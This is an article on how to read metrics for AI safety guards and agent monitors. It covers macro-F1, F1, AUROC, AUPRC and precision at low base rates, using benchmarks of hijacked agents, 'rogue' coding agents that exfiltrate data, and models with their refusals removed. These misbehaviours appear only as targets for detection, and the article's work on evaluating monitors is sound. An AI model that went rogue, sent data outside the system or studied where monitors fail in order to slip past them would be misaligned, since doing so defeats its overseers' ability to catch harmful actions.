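Zaratiana and colleagues state that all benchmark results for their guard, GLiGuard, are macro-averaged F1, and they report 97.7 on SimpleSafetyTests and 99.0 on HarmBench. An imperfect guard can't get a two-class macro-F1 above 50 on a set with only harmful prompts, so these scores must be a different metric.

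The table almost certainly gives F1 for the harmful class for the competing guards. Its scores for WildGuard on four benchmarks are identical to those in *GuardReasoner*, where Liu and colleagues state that harmful items are the positive class. The competitors' SimpleSafetyTests scores also correspond to whole numbers of caught prompts. GLiGuard's own score of 97.7 does not, since catching 95 of 100 prompts gives an F1 of 97.4 and catching 96 gives 98.0. The 97.7 could be an average over several runs or come from a different version of the set, so a reader can't confidently convert it to recall.

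Papers also use "macro-F1" for different averages. In *HaloGuard 1.0*, it is the plain mean of F1 over seven benchmarks rather than over classes. Oblakov and colleagues avoid this confusion by defining "macro-F1" as the average over the safe and unsafe classes and "harm-F1" as the F1 for the unsafe class alone. On one of their test sets, macro-F1 is 0.866 and harm-F1 is 0.852.

When both classes have a reasonable number of items, macro-F1 is a better guide than F1 alone, if readers know its baseline. Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) use it in *PL-Guard*, a Polish-language safety benchmark. Their test set has 50 items for each of 14 kinds of hazard and 200 safe items. They call it balanced, and the hazards are, but 700 of the 900 items are unsafe. A guard that flagged everything would get a respectable F1 of 0.875 but a macro-F1 of 0.4375, which is lower than nearly every result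 in the paper.

The exception is OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano when its prompt includes one example of each hazard. Its macro-F1 is then 0.437, practically the same as the constant baseline, compared with 0.690 without examples. The model may have stopped answering "safe" almost entirely. The examples raised its score for naming the kind of hazard from 0.358 to 0.409, so it could still recognize hazards, which supports this explanation.

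However, the macro-F1 doesn't show which fault the model has. A guard that cleared all 200 safe items and missed about 507 of the 700 unsafe ones would also get 0.437. A developer would fix these two faults in opposite ways, and telling them apart requires the error rates for each class or the confusion matrix.

### F1 when harmful items are rare

With few harmful items, the flag-everything baseline is close to zero, but F1 becomes very sensitive to false alarms. The two runs of HiveTraceGuard-Pro that Oblakov and colleagues made on the same 945 replies show by how much. Their published error rates are precise enough to recover the counts:

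| Setup | TP | FN | FP | Recall | FPR | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with other guards | 51 | 10 | 23 | 0.836 | 0.026 | 0.689 | 0.756 |
| Internal evaluation | 50 | 11 | 38 | 0.820 | 0.043 | 0.568 | 0.671 |

F1 falls by 0.085 between the two runs. The extra miss alone would lower it by 0.009, so the extra false alarms account for nearly all of the drop, although they affect only 1.7% of the benign replies. If half of the replies had been harmful and each run had kept its error rates, F1 would have fallen only from 0.898 to 0.880.

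Two runs of the same guard differ by 0.085 in F1, a gap that would look like a clear difference in quality between two different guards. Accuracy on these replies changes too little. It falls only from 0.965 to 0.948, and a detector that flagged nothing would get 0.935.

The drop in F1 reflects a real increase in the share of flagged replies that are harmless. A person who reads every flagged reply finds that 31% are harmless in the first setup and 43% in the second. If the replies resemble real traffic, this share determines the person's workload, and F1 is sensitive to it.

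The best argument for F1 comes from its origin in information retrieval, where a system searches a large collection for a few relevant documents. The number of irrelevant documents that the system correctly leaves out, which F1 ignores, depends mostly on the size of the collection, so it is a poor measure of the system's quality. Lipton and colleagues note that researchers widely use F1 when one class is rare.

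The same reasoning applies to a security team that investigates every session a monitor flags and none of the others. Suppose an evaluator adds 9,000 obviously harmless prompts to the mirrored set, and B flags none of them. B's accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.99 and its false-positive rate falls from 10% to 1%, although B is no better at the difficult prompts. Its F1 stays at 0.265 because it still has 18 catches, 2 misses and 98 false alarms.

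The argument is weaker for a guard placed between users and a model. Each true negative is an ordinary request that the guard let through, and the share of ordinary requests it blocks matters in its own right. Lipton and colleagues make a similar objection about classifying tumors as benign or malignant, where researchers have used F1 although both kinds of error do serious harm. Wang and colleagues also advise against reporting F1 alone when true negatives matter.

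Even the security team should check whether F1 weighs misses against false alarms the way it would. In HiveTraceGuard-Pro's first setup, one more miss would lower F1 by 0.009 and one more false alarm would lower it by just under 0.006, so a miss counts as much as about 1.7 false alarms. A team that would gladly investigate 100 harmless sessions to catch one hijacked agent would do better to set its threshold from that 100-to-1 ratio than from F1.

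## What happens to AUROC when one class is almost absent?

A detector can't raise its AUROC by giving a constant answer. Detector A flags everything, so every harmful–benign pair is a tie and its AUROC is 0.5 on both example sets. Detector B, which gets 90% of each class right, has an AUROC of 0.9 on both. AUROC therefore ranks the two detectors correctly, while accuracy and F1 may not. But an AUROC may be based on very little evidence. On the mostly harmful set, it relies on only 20 benign prompts, and on a single-class set it is undefined.

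*The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explains the area for medical tests as the probability that a random diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a random healthy one. It also notes that the Wilcoxon statistic, already well studied, estimates the same probability. For a detector, a test set with P harmful items and N benign ones gives P × N pairs to compare.

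### Sets with no pairs

If either class is missing, P × N is 0 and AUROC is 0/0. Since scikit-learn's *Version 1.6* (2024), the library's AUROC function has returned NaN ("not a number") with a warning. Earlier versions raised an error. The release notes for scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026) list no change to this behavior, and the reference page for scikit-learn's *roc_auc_score* doesn't mention the single-class case. CausalML's *Source code for sklearn.metrics._ranking*, a copy of the relevant file, shows that the function for a related curve, which plots misses against false alarms, still raises an error when only one class is present.

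A plain average that includes a NaN is also NaN, so evaluation code often removes NaNs. The wrapper described in *skfp.metrics.auroc score*, a documentation page for the Python chemistry library scikit-fingerprints, leaves out any cross-validation fold with constant labels by default. Users can instead have it fill in a number, and the page gives 0.5 and 1.0 as examples. A log that a user posted on GitHub in 2024 shows another library, PyCaret, replacing a failed AUROC with 0.0, although it doesn't make clear whether a missing class caused the failure.

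These choices can change a headline result. Suppose a guard has an AUROC of 0.80 in each of four categories of harm, and a fifth category contains only harmful prompts. The average is 0.80 if the code drops the fifth category, 0.74 if it fills in 0.5, 0.84 if it fills in 1.0 and 0.64 if it fills in 0.0. Dropping the category is the most honest option if the evaluator reports the omission. Otherwise, readers will assume that the average covers all five.

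An evaluator can also create single-class sets by accident when using the bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty. The bootstrap draws many new sets of the same size from the original items, with replacement, and recalculates the score on each. If the rarer class has m items in a large set, the share of draws that contain none of them is about e^(−m), which is 37% for one item, 5% for three and 0.7% for five. AUROC is undefined on those draws, and if the code silently skips them, the interval is based only on the rest. Drawing from each class separately keeps both classes in every draw.

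### Why the base rate drops out

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write the score in a form that makes its independence from the base rate easy to see:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t), where t is the score of a random harmful item

This formula sets the threshold at each harmful item's score, finds the share of benign items that score higher, and averages those shares over the harmful items. The result depends on how scores are distributed within each class, not on π.

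The same holds for estimates from small samples. The expected value for each harmful–benign pair is the true AUROC, so the average over all P × N pairs has that expected value too, whatever P and N are. Even a test set with one benign prompt would give the right AUROC on average over many repetitions, although any single result could be far off.

All this assumes that the proportions of the classes change but the kinds of items in each class don't. Evaluators often change both at once. For example, if Abbasi and colleagues had counted failed attacks on agents as negatives, the positive share of their test set would have fallen sharply. AUROC would probably have changed too, because a run with a failed attack looks more like a successful hijack than a run with no attack does. That change would have come from the harder negatives rather than the new base rate. For the same reason, an AUROC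 measured against suspicious-looking safe prompts doesn't carry over to ordinary traffic.

### How much the estimate can move

The mostly harmful set has 980 × 20 = 19,600 pairs of harmful and benign prompts, but its AUROC is also the average of only 20 numbers, one for each benign prompt. Each number is the share of harmful prompts that score higher than that benign prompt. If one benign prompt moves from the bottom of the ranking to the top, its number falls from 1 to 0 and AUROC falls by 1/20, or 0.05. Moving one harmful prompt changes AUROC by at most 1/980, or about 0.001.

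Hanley and McNeil gave a formula for the standard error. With A for the AUROC, it is:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (P × N)

Q₁ is the probability that two random harmful items both score higher than the same random benign item. Q₂ is the probability that one random harmful item scores higher than two random benign items. Both depend on the score distributions, and the formula comes with convenient approximations that need only A:

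Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

For an AUROC of 0.9, Q₁ − A² is 0.0082 and Q₂ − A² is 0.0426. On the mostly harmful set, SE² is (0.09 + 979 × 0.0082 + 19 × 0.0426) / 19,600, or about 0.00045, so the standard error is 0.021.

The next table repeats the calculation for other sets. The last column gives the standard error for detector B, whose AUROC is also 0.9. Because B outputs only yes or no, its AUROC is the mean of recall and specificity, and its standard error can be calculated from the standard errors of those two rates.

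| Harmful items | Benign items | Harmful share | SE, Hanley–McNeil | SE, detector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 50% | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 980 | 20 | 98% | 0.021 | 0.034 |
| 20 | 980 | 2% | 0.046 | 0.034 |
| 20 | 20 | 50% | 0.051 | 0.047 |
| 20 | 9,980 | 0.2% | 0.046 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 9,800 | 2% | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| 2,000 | 98,000 | 2% | 0.005 | 0.003 |

In the table, the standard error of AUROC depends much more on the number of harmful items than on their share. With 20 harmful items, the standard error is about the same whether they make up 2% or 0.2% of the set, and slightly higher with an even split of 20 and 20. If the share stays at 2% and the number of harmful items rises from 20 to 2,000, the standard error falls to a tenth. Adding 9,000 benign prompts to the mirrored set would barely improve the AUROC estimate, while adding 180 harmful ones would cut the standard error by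 about two thirds.

In the second and third rows, B's error is 0.034 on both sets, but the Hanley–McNeil error more than doubles, from 0.021 to 0.046, when harmful items are the rare class. This asymmetry comes from the approximations for Q₁ and Q₂, which are exact if the scores in both classes follow exponential distributions. Under those distributions, an AUROC of 0.9 means that the average harmful score is nine times the average benign score, so benign scores cluster near the bottom of the scale while harmful scores spread from the bottom to far above it.

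Under that assumption, nearly all benign items rank similarly against the harmful ones, so AUROC depends little on which 20 benign items the evaluator draws. Harmful items vary much more, with some scoring higher than every benign item and others scoring in the same range as the benign items, so a sample of 20 harmful items can easily make AUROC too high or too low.

Real detectors may show the opposite pattern. If a guard scored almost every harmful prompt near 1 and spread benign prompts over the whole range, its error would be 0.046 with 20 benign prompts and 0.021 with 20 harmful ones. An evaluator who applies the formula to the mostly harmful set could then report less than half of the true uncertainty.

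The DeLong method avoids the assumption by measuring how much the positions of the items in each class vary. The *ROC curves* page in the manual for MedCalc, a statistics program, recommends it over the Hanley–McNeil method, and Stata's *roctab* uses it by default. The DeLong method is the better choice for a published result, but with 20 benign prompts it estimates their variation from only 20 numbers, so its standard error is rough. The Hanley–McNeil formula is still useful for planning, since it needs only a guess at the AUROC.

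### Ten runs in each group

A comparison of safety-testing tools shows how uncertain AUROC can be when both groups are small. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) is about comparing the safety of language models for uses that have no labeled benchmark, such as Norwegian public services. In its tool, SimpleAudit, one language model plays a user who probes the model under test, and another grades the conversation.

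To check that the tool responds to a real difference in safety, they tested ordinary models and "abliterated" copies, which have been modified to remove the tendency to refuse harmful requests. They ran each version through the same scenarios ten times. AUROC here is the share of the 100 pairs of runs, one from each version, that the tool puts in the right order. The groups are equal in size, so any uncertainty comes from the small number of runs, not from imbalance.

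Gautam and colleagues applied the same check to Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic that scores conversations on 38 dimensions. On the dimension for unprompted bizarre behavior, the AUROC for a 9-billion-parameter model was 0.390, with a 95% interval from 0.180 to 0.635. The estimate suggests that the dimension ranks the two versions in the wrong order, but the interval also includes no relationship (0.5) and a modest one in the correct direction. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives a similar range, from 0.14 to 0.64. With ten runs per group, one run can change the AUROC by up to 0.1.

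Differences between AUROC values are even harder to interpret. With one grading model, a stronger auditor lowered SimpleAudit's AUROC at all three model sizes, including from 0.970 to 0.890 for the smallest model. Gautam and colleagues attribute this to harder probing, which pushes the scores of safe models down towards those of the abliterated ones. They may be right, but the drop of 0.08 is slightly smaller than its standard error, about 0.09 by the Hanley–McNeil formula. With a larger grading model, the stronger auditor raised the AUROC for the smallest model from 0.955 to 1.000.

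The opposite problem appears when the two groups separate perfectly. Of the 24 AUROC values published for SimpleAudit and Petri's "concerning" dimension, 15 are 1.000 with an interval from 1.000 to 1.000. An interval with no width implies that there is no uncertainty, which ten runs per group cannot establish. In another case, a single safe run scored low enough to fall among the abliterated ones, and that alone reduced AUROC to 0.980 and widened the interval to run from 0.920 to 1.000.

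These intervals come from the percentile bootstrap, which recalculates AUROC on each redrawn set and reports the range of the middle 95% of results. If every observed safe run scores higher than every observed abliterated run, the same is true in every redrawn set, because redrawing only repeats or omits runs. Every recalculated AUROC is therefore 1, and so are both ends of the interval. The interval doesn't account for the possibility that an eleventh run might have overlapped with the other class.

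Switching to a standard-error formula doesn't help when the AUROC is 1. The Hanley–McNeil standard error is 0 because Q₁, Q₂ and A² all equal 1. The DeLong standard error is also 0, because all items in a class have the same position relative to the other class.

We can get an interval that doesn't collapse by pairing each safe run with a different abliterated run before looking at the scores. This gives ten independent comparisons. If the true AUROC is θ, the probability that all ten come out right is at most θ¹⁰, which is 5% when θ is 0.74. So 0.74 is a 95% lower confidence limit, however the scores are distributed. Treating all 100 pairs as independent would give a limit of 0.97, which is too high because each run appears in ten pairs. MedCalc offers an exact binomial interval for AUROC, and anyone who uses such an interval should check how many independent comparisons it assumes.

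The limit of 0.74 is cautious because it uses only ten of the 100 comparisons. If we assume exponential scores, as in the Hanley–McNeil approximation, we can use all 100. The lower limit then rises to 0.88, the true AUROC that would produce perfect separation in 5% of repetitions. For a perfect result on the mostly harmful set, using only independent comparisons gives a lower limit of 0.86, because only 20 separate pairs are possible. An evaluator can report the cautious limit and, if the scores seem to fit a particular distribution, add the tighter limit based on that distribution.

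The SimpleAudit runs all used the same eight scenarios, so these intervals describe what would happen if someone repeated the same test on the same models. They don't cover new scenarios. Gautam and colleagues state that their claims hold only for a fixed set of scenarios.

### Is AUROC misleading on imbalanced data?

McDermott and colleagues dispute the widespread belief that AUROC overstates detectors' performance when positives are rare, and that AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is the better measure. They used language models to help search more than 1.5 million papers for this claim, and found that authors often make it without a citation or attribute it to papers that contain no argument for it.

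McDermott and colleagues compare AUROC and AUPRC by how much each rises when a model corrects a ranking mistake. Suppose a harmful item sits directly below a benign one, and a better model swaps them. AUROC rises by the same amount wherever in the ranking the swap happens, 1/19,600 on either example set. AUPRC rises more for swaps near the top. They conclude that the choice between the two should depend on the intended use, not the class balance. If nobody has yet decided how to use a detector, there is no reason to value one swap over another, and AUROC is a reasonable way to compare models.

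This defense is sound for what AUROC measures. With enough items of the rarer class, AUROC reliably estimates how well a detector ranks harmful items above benign ones, and the estimate means the same thing at any base rate. But ranking over the whole range may not be what a particular user needs.

Two more invented detectors show why it may not be. Detector C scores 80% of harmful prompts higher than any benign prompt, and can't tell the other 20% from benign prompts at all. Detector D scores a tenth of benign prompts, perhaps questions from security researchers, higher than any harmful prompt, and scores all the other benign prompts lower than any harmful one. Their recall depends on how many false alarms the user accepts:

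| False-positive rate | Recall, detector C | Recall, detector D |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 1% | 80% | 0% |
| 10% | 82% | 100% |
| 50% | 90% | 100% |
| **AUROC** | **0.90** | **0.90** |

A company that can accept blocking at most 1% of harmless requests would find C useful and D worthless. A company that sends everything suspicious to a second, more careful check might accept a false-positive rate of 10% and prefer D, which misses nothing at that rate. AUROC doesn't help either company choose, because it averages recall over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. Rates above 10% make up 90% of that range, and few services would run a guard that blocks more than 10% of harmless requests.

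The two sides are therefore closer than they seem. McDermott and colleagues also recommend correcting mistakes at the top of the ranking first if false alarms are a heavy burden and fairness between groups isn't a concern. A security team with time to investigate only a few sessions a day is often in that position. This is more common when harm is rare, because even a low false-positive rate then produces many more false alarms than catches. But the reason to look beyond AUROC is the team's limited capacity. A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that most alarms will be real.

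Detectors with the same AUROC, such as C and D, can also differ widely in uncertainty. On the mostly harmful set, the standard error is 0.015 for C and 0.067 for D. C ranks all benign prompts similarly relative to the harmful ones, so 20 of them are a good sample. D's result depends on how many of the 20 come from the tenth of benign prompts that it misranks. About 12% of samples would include none of these, giving D a perfect AUROC.

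One compromise is to calculate the area only over low false-positive rates. The max_fpr setting in scikit-learn's AUROC function does this, and rescales the partial area so that an uninformative detector gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. With the limit at 1%, C would get 0.90 and D 0.50 on a large test set, which correctly ranks C above D for the company that can block only 1% of harmless requests.

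However, restricting the range makes the shortage of benign items much worse. With 20 benign prompts, the measured false-positive rate can only be 0%, 5%, 10% and so on, so 0% is the only measurable rate below 1%. If no scores tie, the partial area then depends on the share of harmful prompts that score higher than the highest-scoring benign prompt, and the other 19 benign prompts have no effect.

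## What does a score say about precision when harm is rare?

A detector's precision is the probability that an alarm it raises is real, which is what the person receiving the alarm needs to know. Precision depends on how common harm is where the detector runs, and test sets rarely have the same base rate. But if a test set has enough items of both classes to measure recall and the false-positive rate, an evaluator can calculate the expected precision at any other base rate.

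### From error rates to precision

Suppose detector B flags 90% of harmful prompts and 10% of benign ones, and it is run on 10,000 prompts, of which 1% are harmful. B flags 90 of the 100 harmful prompts and 990 of the 9,900 benign ones. Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged prompts are harmful, so its precision is 0.083.

Bayes' rule gives the general formula. The probability that a flagged item is harmful equals the probability that an item is both harmful and flagged, divided by the probability that the detector flags an item at all. An item is harmful and flagged with probability π·TPR, and benign and flagged with probability (1 − π)·FPR. Therefore:

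precision at π = π·TPR / [π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR]

This is the formula from the first section, except that π is now the base rate where the detector will run instead of the base rate in the test set. Dividing the false alarms by the catches gives a version that is easier to use:

false alarms per catch = [(1 − π) / π] × (FPR / TPR)

At a base rate of 1%, (1 − π) / π is 99, so for half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate must be 1/99 of the recall. At B's recall, that is about 0.9%.

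| Base rate | B's precision | False alarms per catch | FPR needed for a precision of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.900 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10% | 0.500 | 1 | 10% |
| 2% | 0.155 | 5.4 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 0.083 | 11 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.009 | 111 | 0.09% |

At a base rate of 1%, catching every harmful prompt would raise B's precision only from 0.083 to 0.092 if its false-positive rate stayed at 10%. Lowering that rate to 1%, with recall unchanged, would raise precision to 0.476.

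The formula needs both error rates, so we can't estimate precision at any base rate from a set with only harmful items, and a set with very few benign items gives a poor estimate. If B flags 2 of the 20 benign prompts in the mostly harmful set, the 95% interval for its false-positive rate runs from about 1% to 32%, and its precision at a base rate of 1% could be from 0.03 to 0.42.

As with AUROC, applying the test result to real use assumes that each class has the same distribution of scores in both. If attacks are harder to recognize in use, or benign items are easier to mistake for attacks, the estimate is wrong even if the base rate is right.

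### Hijacked agents at a 2% attack rate

Abbasi and colleagues applied this formula to detectors that use the record of an AI agent's session to detect whether an attacker has hijacked the agent. They trained simple detectors on 8,775 synthetic sessions from AgentDrift. The behavioral model uses ten features, such as the length of the session and the variety of tools, and the combined model adds the number of times the agent called each tool. The sequence model is a small neural network that uses the order of the calls, and the text model uses the words in the record.

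Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta's LlamaFirewall toolkit that needs no training on these data. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions, and uses the model to judge whether the latest action pursues a goal that the user didn't set. They ran it with two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The test set contained 831 successful hijacks, 600 ordinary benign sessions and 225 hard negatives, which are benign sessions that closely resemble attacks. For each trained detector, Abbasi and colleagues set the threshold at the score that 80% of the hijacked training sessions reached, and didn't adjust it on the test data. A security team would also have to choose its threshold before seeing the sessions it will monitor. AlignmentCheck used its own rule, flagging a session if it flagged any step.

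| Detector | AUROC | Recall | FPR | Precision at 2% | Alerts per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral model | 0.830 | 0.795 | 0.284 | 0.054 | 294 |
| Combined model | 0.879 | 0.771 | 0.192 | 0.076 | 203 |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.682 | 0.045 | 0.238 | 58 |
| Text model | 0.999 | 0.763 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 15 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama | 0.856 | 0.847 | 0.221 | 0.073 | 233 |
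| AlignmentCheck with Claude | 0.817 | 0.874 | 0.313 | 0.054 | 324 |

The combined model has an AUROC of 0.879, but its precision is low when attacks are rare. If attackers hijack 20 of every 1,000 sessions, the model catches about 15 of them and raises about 188 false alerts, or 12.2 for every correct alert. At an attack rate of 0.1%, its precision would be 0.004.

The sequence model does better, with about three false alerts for every real one, but it catches only 68% of hijacks. Its threshold was set to catch 80%. The text model raised no false alerts, but its true precision could plausibly be as low as 0.77. We can't use its result to predict performance on real traffic, because the program that generated AgentDrift used different wording for each kind of session. For example, the token "2026" appears in 74% of benign training sessions and in under 5% of hijacked ones.

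The kind of benign session matters as much as the attack rate. The combined model flags 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. Its overall false-positive rate is the average of these two, weighted by how common each kind is:

| Benign sessions in the mix | FPR | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions only | 0.118 | 0.117 |
| The test set's mix, 27% hard negatives | 0.192 | 0.076 |
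| Hard negatives only | 0.387 | 0.039 |

Replacing the ordinary sessions with hard negatives cuts precision to a third, as would lowering the attack rate from 2% to about 0.6%. A published precision is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the benign items, and the 27% in AgentDrift was a design choice.

Abbasi and colleagues also ran AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo, whose records come from real runs of agents. With Llama, it had an AUROC of 0.930 and flagged 90.0% of the hijacked sessions and 17.3% of the benign ones, so its precision at a 2% attack rate would be 0.096. Flagging a whole session when any one step is flagged probably contributes to the false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flagged 2% of steps, independently of one another, it would flag 18% of benign sessions with ten steps.

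With Claude, AlignmentCheck had almost the same AUROC, 0.934, but it flagged only 3.8% of benign sessions, and its precision would be 0.320 if 2% of sessions were harmful. A reader couldn't tell from the two AUROC values alone that one version raises several times as many false alarms as the other. The 3.8% is about 15 of AgentDojo's 392 benign sessions, so the precision is uncertain, with an interval from 0.203 to 0.591. Precision would also be much lower on AgentDrift, at 0.054, because the Claude version flagged 31.3% of benign sessions there.

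These results don't establish how commercial monitors perform, because Abbasi and colleagues built most of the detectors themselves, ran AlignmentCheck without the rest of LlamaFirewall, and chose the 2% attack rate for illustration. The arithmetic still applies to other detectors. At a 2% attack rate, a detector with 80% recall needs a false-positive rate of about 1.6% for half of its alerts to be real, and a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a rate that low.

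### Monitors tested at a stated base rate

Two other benchmarks for agent monitors report precision at a base rate their designers consider realistic. For *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) had language models generate records of coding agents, based on 127 patterns of security incidents. In the "rogue" records, the agent departs from its task at a known step, for example by sending private data elsewhere. They tested four monitors on 108 rogue records and 108 clean ones, in which an agent does the same kind of task faithfully.

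The full collection also includes a larger test set, in which 639 of 7,935 records (8.1%) are rogue. Felicia and colleagues estimated precision at that base rate from the error rates on the 216 records, rather than measuring it on the larger set. The next table extends their calculation to all four monitors and to a base rate of 1%.

| Monitor | Recall | FPR | Precision at 50% | Precision at 8.1% | Precision at 1% |
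|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Hybrid of patterns and judge | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 23 kinds of rule | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

On the balanced set, 94% of the judge's alerts are correct. At a base rate of 8.1%, the share falls to 60%, which Felicia and colleagues present as evidence that the judge would be useful in practice. At a base rate of 1%, it falls to 15%, or nearly six false alerts for every real one. A team's view of the judge therefore depends heavily on the base rate, which nobody has measured.

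Felicia and colleagues call 8.1% conservative because other benchmarks report higher failure rates, such as 23.9% in ToolEmu. But benchmarks like ToolEmu test agents in risky situations, so their failure rates don't estimate how often agents go rogue in ordinary work. The projection also takes its false-positive rate from clean records that match the rogue ones, then applies it to a collection where most clean records have no rogue counterpart. The judge might raise more or fewer false alarms on these unmatched records.

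The judge's false-positive rate of 5.6% comes from 6 false alarms on 108 records. At a base rate of 1%, the uncertainty in the false-positive rate alone makes a precision anywhere from 0.08 to 0.27 plausible. Felicia and colleagues also tried OpenAI's o4-mini as the judge. Its recall of 88% and false-positive rate of 0.9% would give a precision of 0.50 at the same base rate. But that false-positive rate reflects a single false alarm in 108 records, so precision could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.97. On this evidence, o4-mini looks better for rare harm, but a team couldn't count on half of its alerts being real.

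Precision can also overstate a monitor's performance. The 847 text patterns correctly flag most rogue records, but over three quarters of their alerts come before the agent has done anything wrong. Felicia and colleagues therefore measure how often the alert on a detected rogue record comes within three steps after the first violation. This happens for 89% of the judge's alerts and 23% of the patterns' alerts, compared with 24% for alerts at random steps.

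*PreAct-Bench* (2026) sets a harder problem. A monitor sees only the steps before an agent's first openly unethical action and has to predict whether such an action will follow. Each unethical record is paired with an ethical one for the same task, so the classes are balanced in the main results. The paper then recalculates precision for a base rate of 8% unethical records.

On the balanced data, Google's Gemma3-27B has a higher F1 than GPT-5.4, 0.839 against 0.815. It raises more false alarms, but at an even split it makes up for them by missing only 13.9% of the unethical records, compared with 30.8% for GPT-5.4. When 8% of the records are unethical, Gemma3-27B's precision is 0.349 and GPT-5.4's is 1.000. Recalculating F1 for this base rate from the same error rates reverses the order, with about 0.50 for Gemma3-27B and 0.82 for GPT-5.4.

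The smaller Gemma3-4B flags nearly everything in four of the five subject areas. Its F1 there is about 0.667, the same as flagging every item on balanced data, and its precision at an 8% base rate is 0.080. This behavior is easy to see from precision at a stated base rate, because a monitor whose precision equals the base rate gives no information.

*PreAct-Bench* counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of unethical records and has a precision of at least 0.70 at the 8% base rate. None of the seven models in its main comparison meets both criteria. Qwen3-30B without step-by-step reasoning comes closest, with a precision of 0.892, but it misses 26.8% of unethical records.

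The 8% base rate comes from studies of how often users send malicious queries to chatbots. The paper acknowledges that agents may misbehave at a different rate, but uses 8% as the closest available substitute. Readers who prefer another base rate can convert the results without the original data, because only (1 − π) / π changes in the formula for false alarms per catch. Going from 8% to 1% multiplies false alarms per catch by 8.6. Gemma3-27B's precision would fall from 0.349 to about 0.06, and Qwen3-30B's from 0.892 to about 0.49. GPT-5.4's would stay at 1.000, because a false-positive rate of zero gives perfect precision at every base rate. That rate of zero means only that GPT-5.4 flagged no benign records in this test.

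### Is AUPRC a better summary than AUROC?

Precision changes with the threshold, so researchers often summarize it with AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. They usually compute it as average precision. They set the threshold at each harmful item's score in turn, calculate the precision, and average the results.

A random ranking has an AUPRC of about π because it puts the same share of both classes above any threshold, so the flagged items have the same mix as the whole set. This baseline is about 0.98 on the mostly harmful set and 0.02 on the mirrored one. Detector B has the same error rates on both sets, but its AUPRC is 0.996 on the mostly harmful set and 0.142 on the mirrored set. AUPRC correctly ranks B above the constant detector A on each set, but a reader who doesn't know the baseline could take 0.98 for an excellent result and 0.142 for a terrible one.

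The usual argument for AUPRC is that a ROC curve hides the false alarms that matter when harm is rare. Abbasi and colleagues cite two papers for the underlying point that ROC curves, unlike precision, don't depend on the base rate. Davis and Goadrich (2006) examined the relationship between ROC and precision-recall curves. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) concluded that the precision-recall plot is "more informative than the ROC plot" for imbalanced data.

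Suppose a detector catches 18 of the 20 harmful prompts in the mirrored set, and its false-positive rate at that recall rises from 1% to 2%. The point on the ROC curve moves by a hundredth of the plot's width, but false alarms rise from about 10 to about 20, and precision falls from 0.65 to 0.48. On a balanced set, the same change would lower precision only from 0.99 to 0.98.

McDermott and colleagues, who dispute that this makes AUPRC the better measure, prove that the two areas differ in how they weight false positives. AUROC, as the previous section showed, is one minus the average of FPR(t), where t is the score of a random harmful item. If F(t) is the share of all items that score higher than t, then:

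AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / F(t)]

This formula follows from the definition of precision. Flagged benign items make up (1 − π)·FPR(t) of the whole set, and all flagged items make up F(t). Dividing the first share by the second gives the fraction of flagged items that are benign, which is one minus precision.

AUROC weights every false-positive rate equally, while AUPRC divides each one by the share of all items flagged at that threshold. The weight is therefore 100 at a threshold where the detector flags 1% of items, and 2 where it flags half of them. The factor 1 − π is the same for every detector on a given test set, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

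Because of this weighting, some corrections raise average precision far more than others. Suppose the top two prompts on the mirrored set are in the wrong order, with a benign one first and a harmful one second. Swapping them raises average precision by 0.025. If the same mistake is at ranks 500 and 501, with the other 19 harmful prompts ranked above both, the swap raises average precision by only 0.000004. Both swaps raise AUROC by the same amount.

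AUPRC favors correcting mistakes at high scores, however rare the harm is. This suits a security team with time for only a few alerts. But McDermott and colleagues point out that if a missed case is much worse than a false alarm, the evaluation should favor correcting mistakes at low scores, because harmful items with low scores are the ones the detector is most likely to miss. Missed cases could easily be much worse than false alarms for a monitor that looks for catastrophic actions by AI agents.

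Detectors C and D from the previous section, which both have an AUROC of 0.90, make this concrete. C ranks most harmful prompts above every benign one, while D's only mistakes are at the very top of the ranking. On large test sets, their AUPRC values would be:

| Base rate | Random ranking | Detector C | Detector D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| 98% | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.987 |

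AUPRC ranks C first at all three base rates, though its lead shrinks from 0.72 when harm is rare to 0.01 when nearly everything is harmful. This ranking suits the company that can block at most 1% of harmless requests, but not the one with a second check.

McDermott and colleagues also warn that AUPRC can favor some groups over others. In a simulation, they gave one group a base rate of 5% and another 1%. They repeatedly tried 15 small random changes to the ranking and kept the one that scored best. When they chose by AUROC, the ranking improved within both groups. When they chose by AUPRC, it improved in the group with the higher base rate and got worse in the other.

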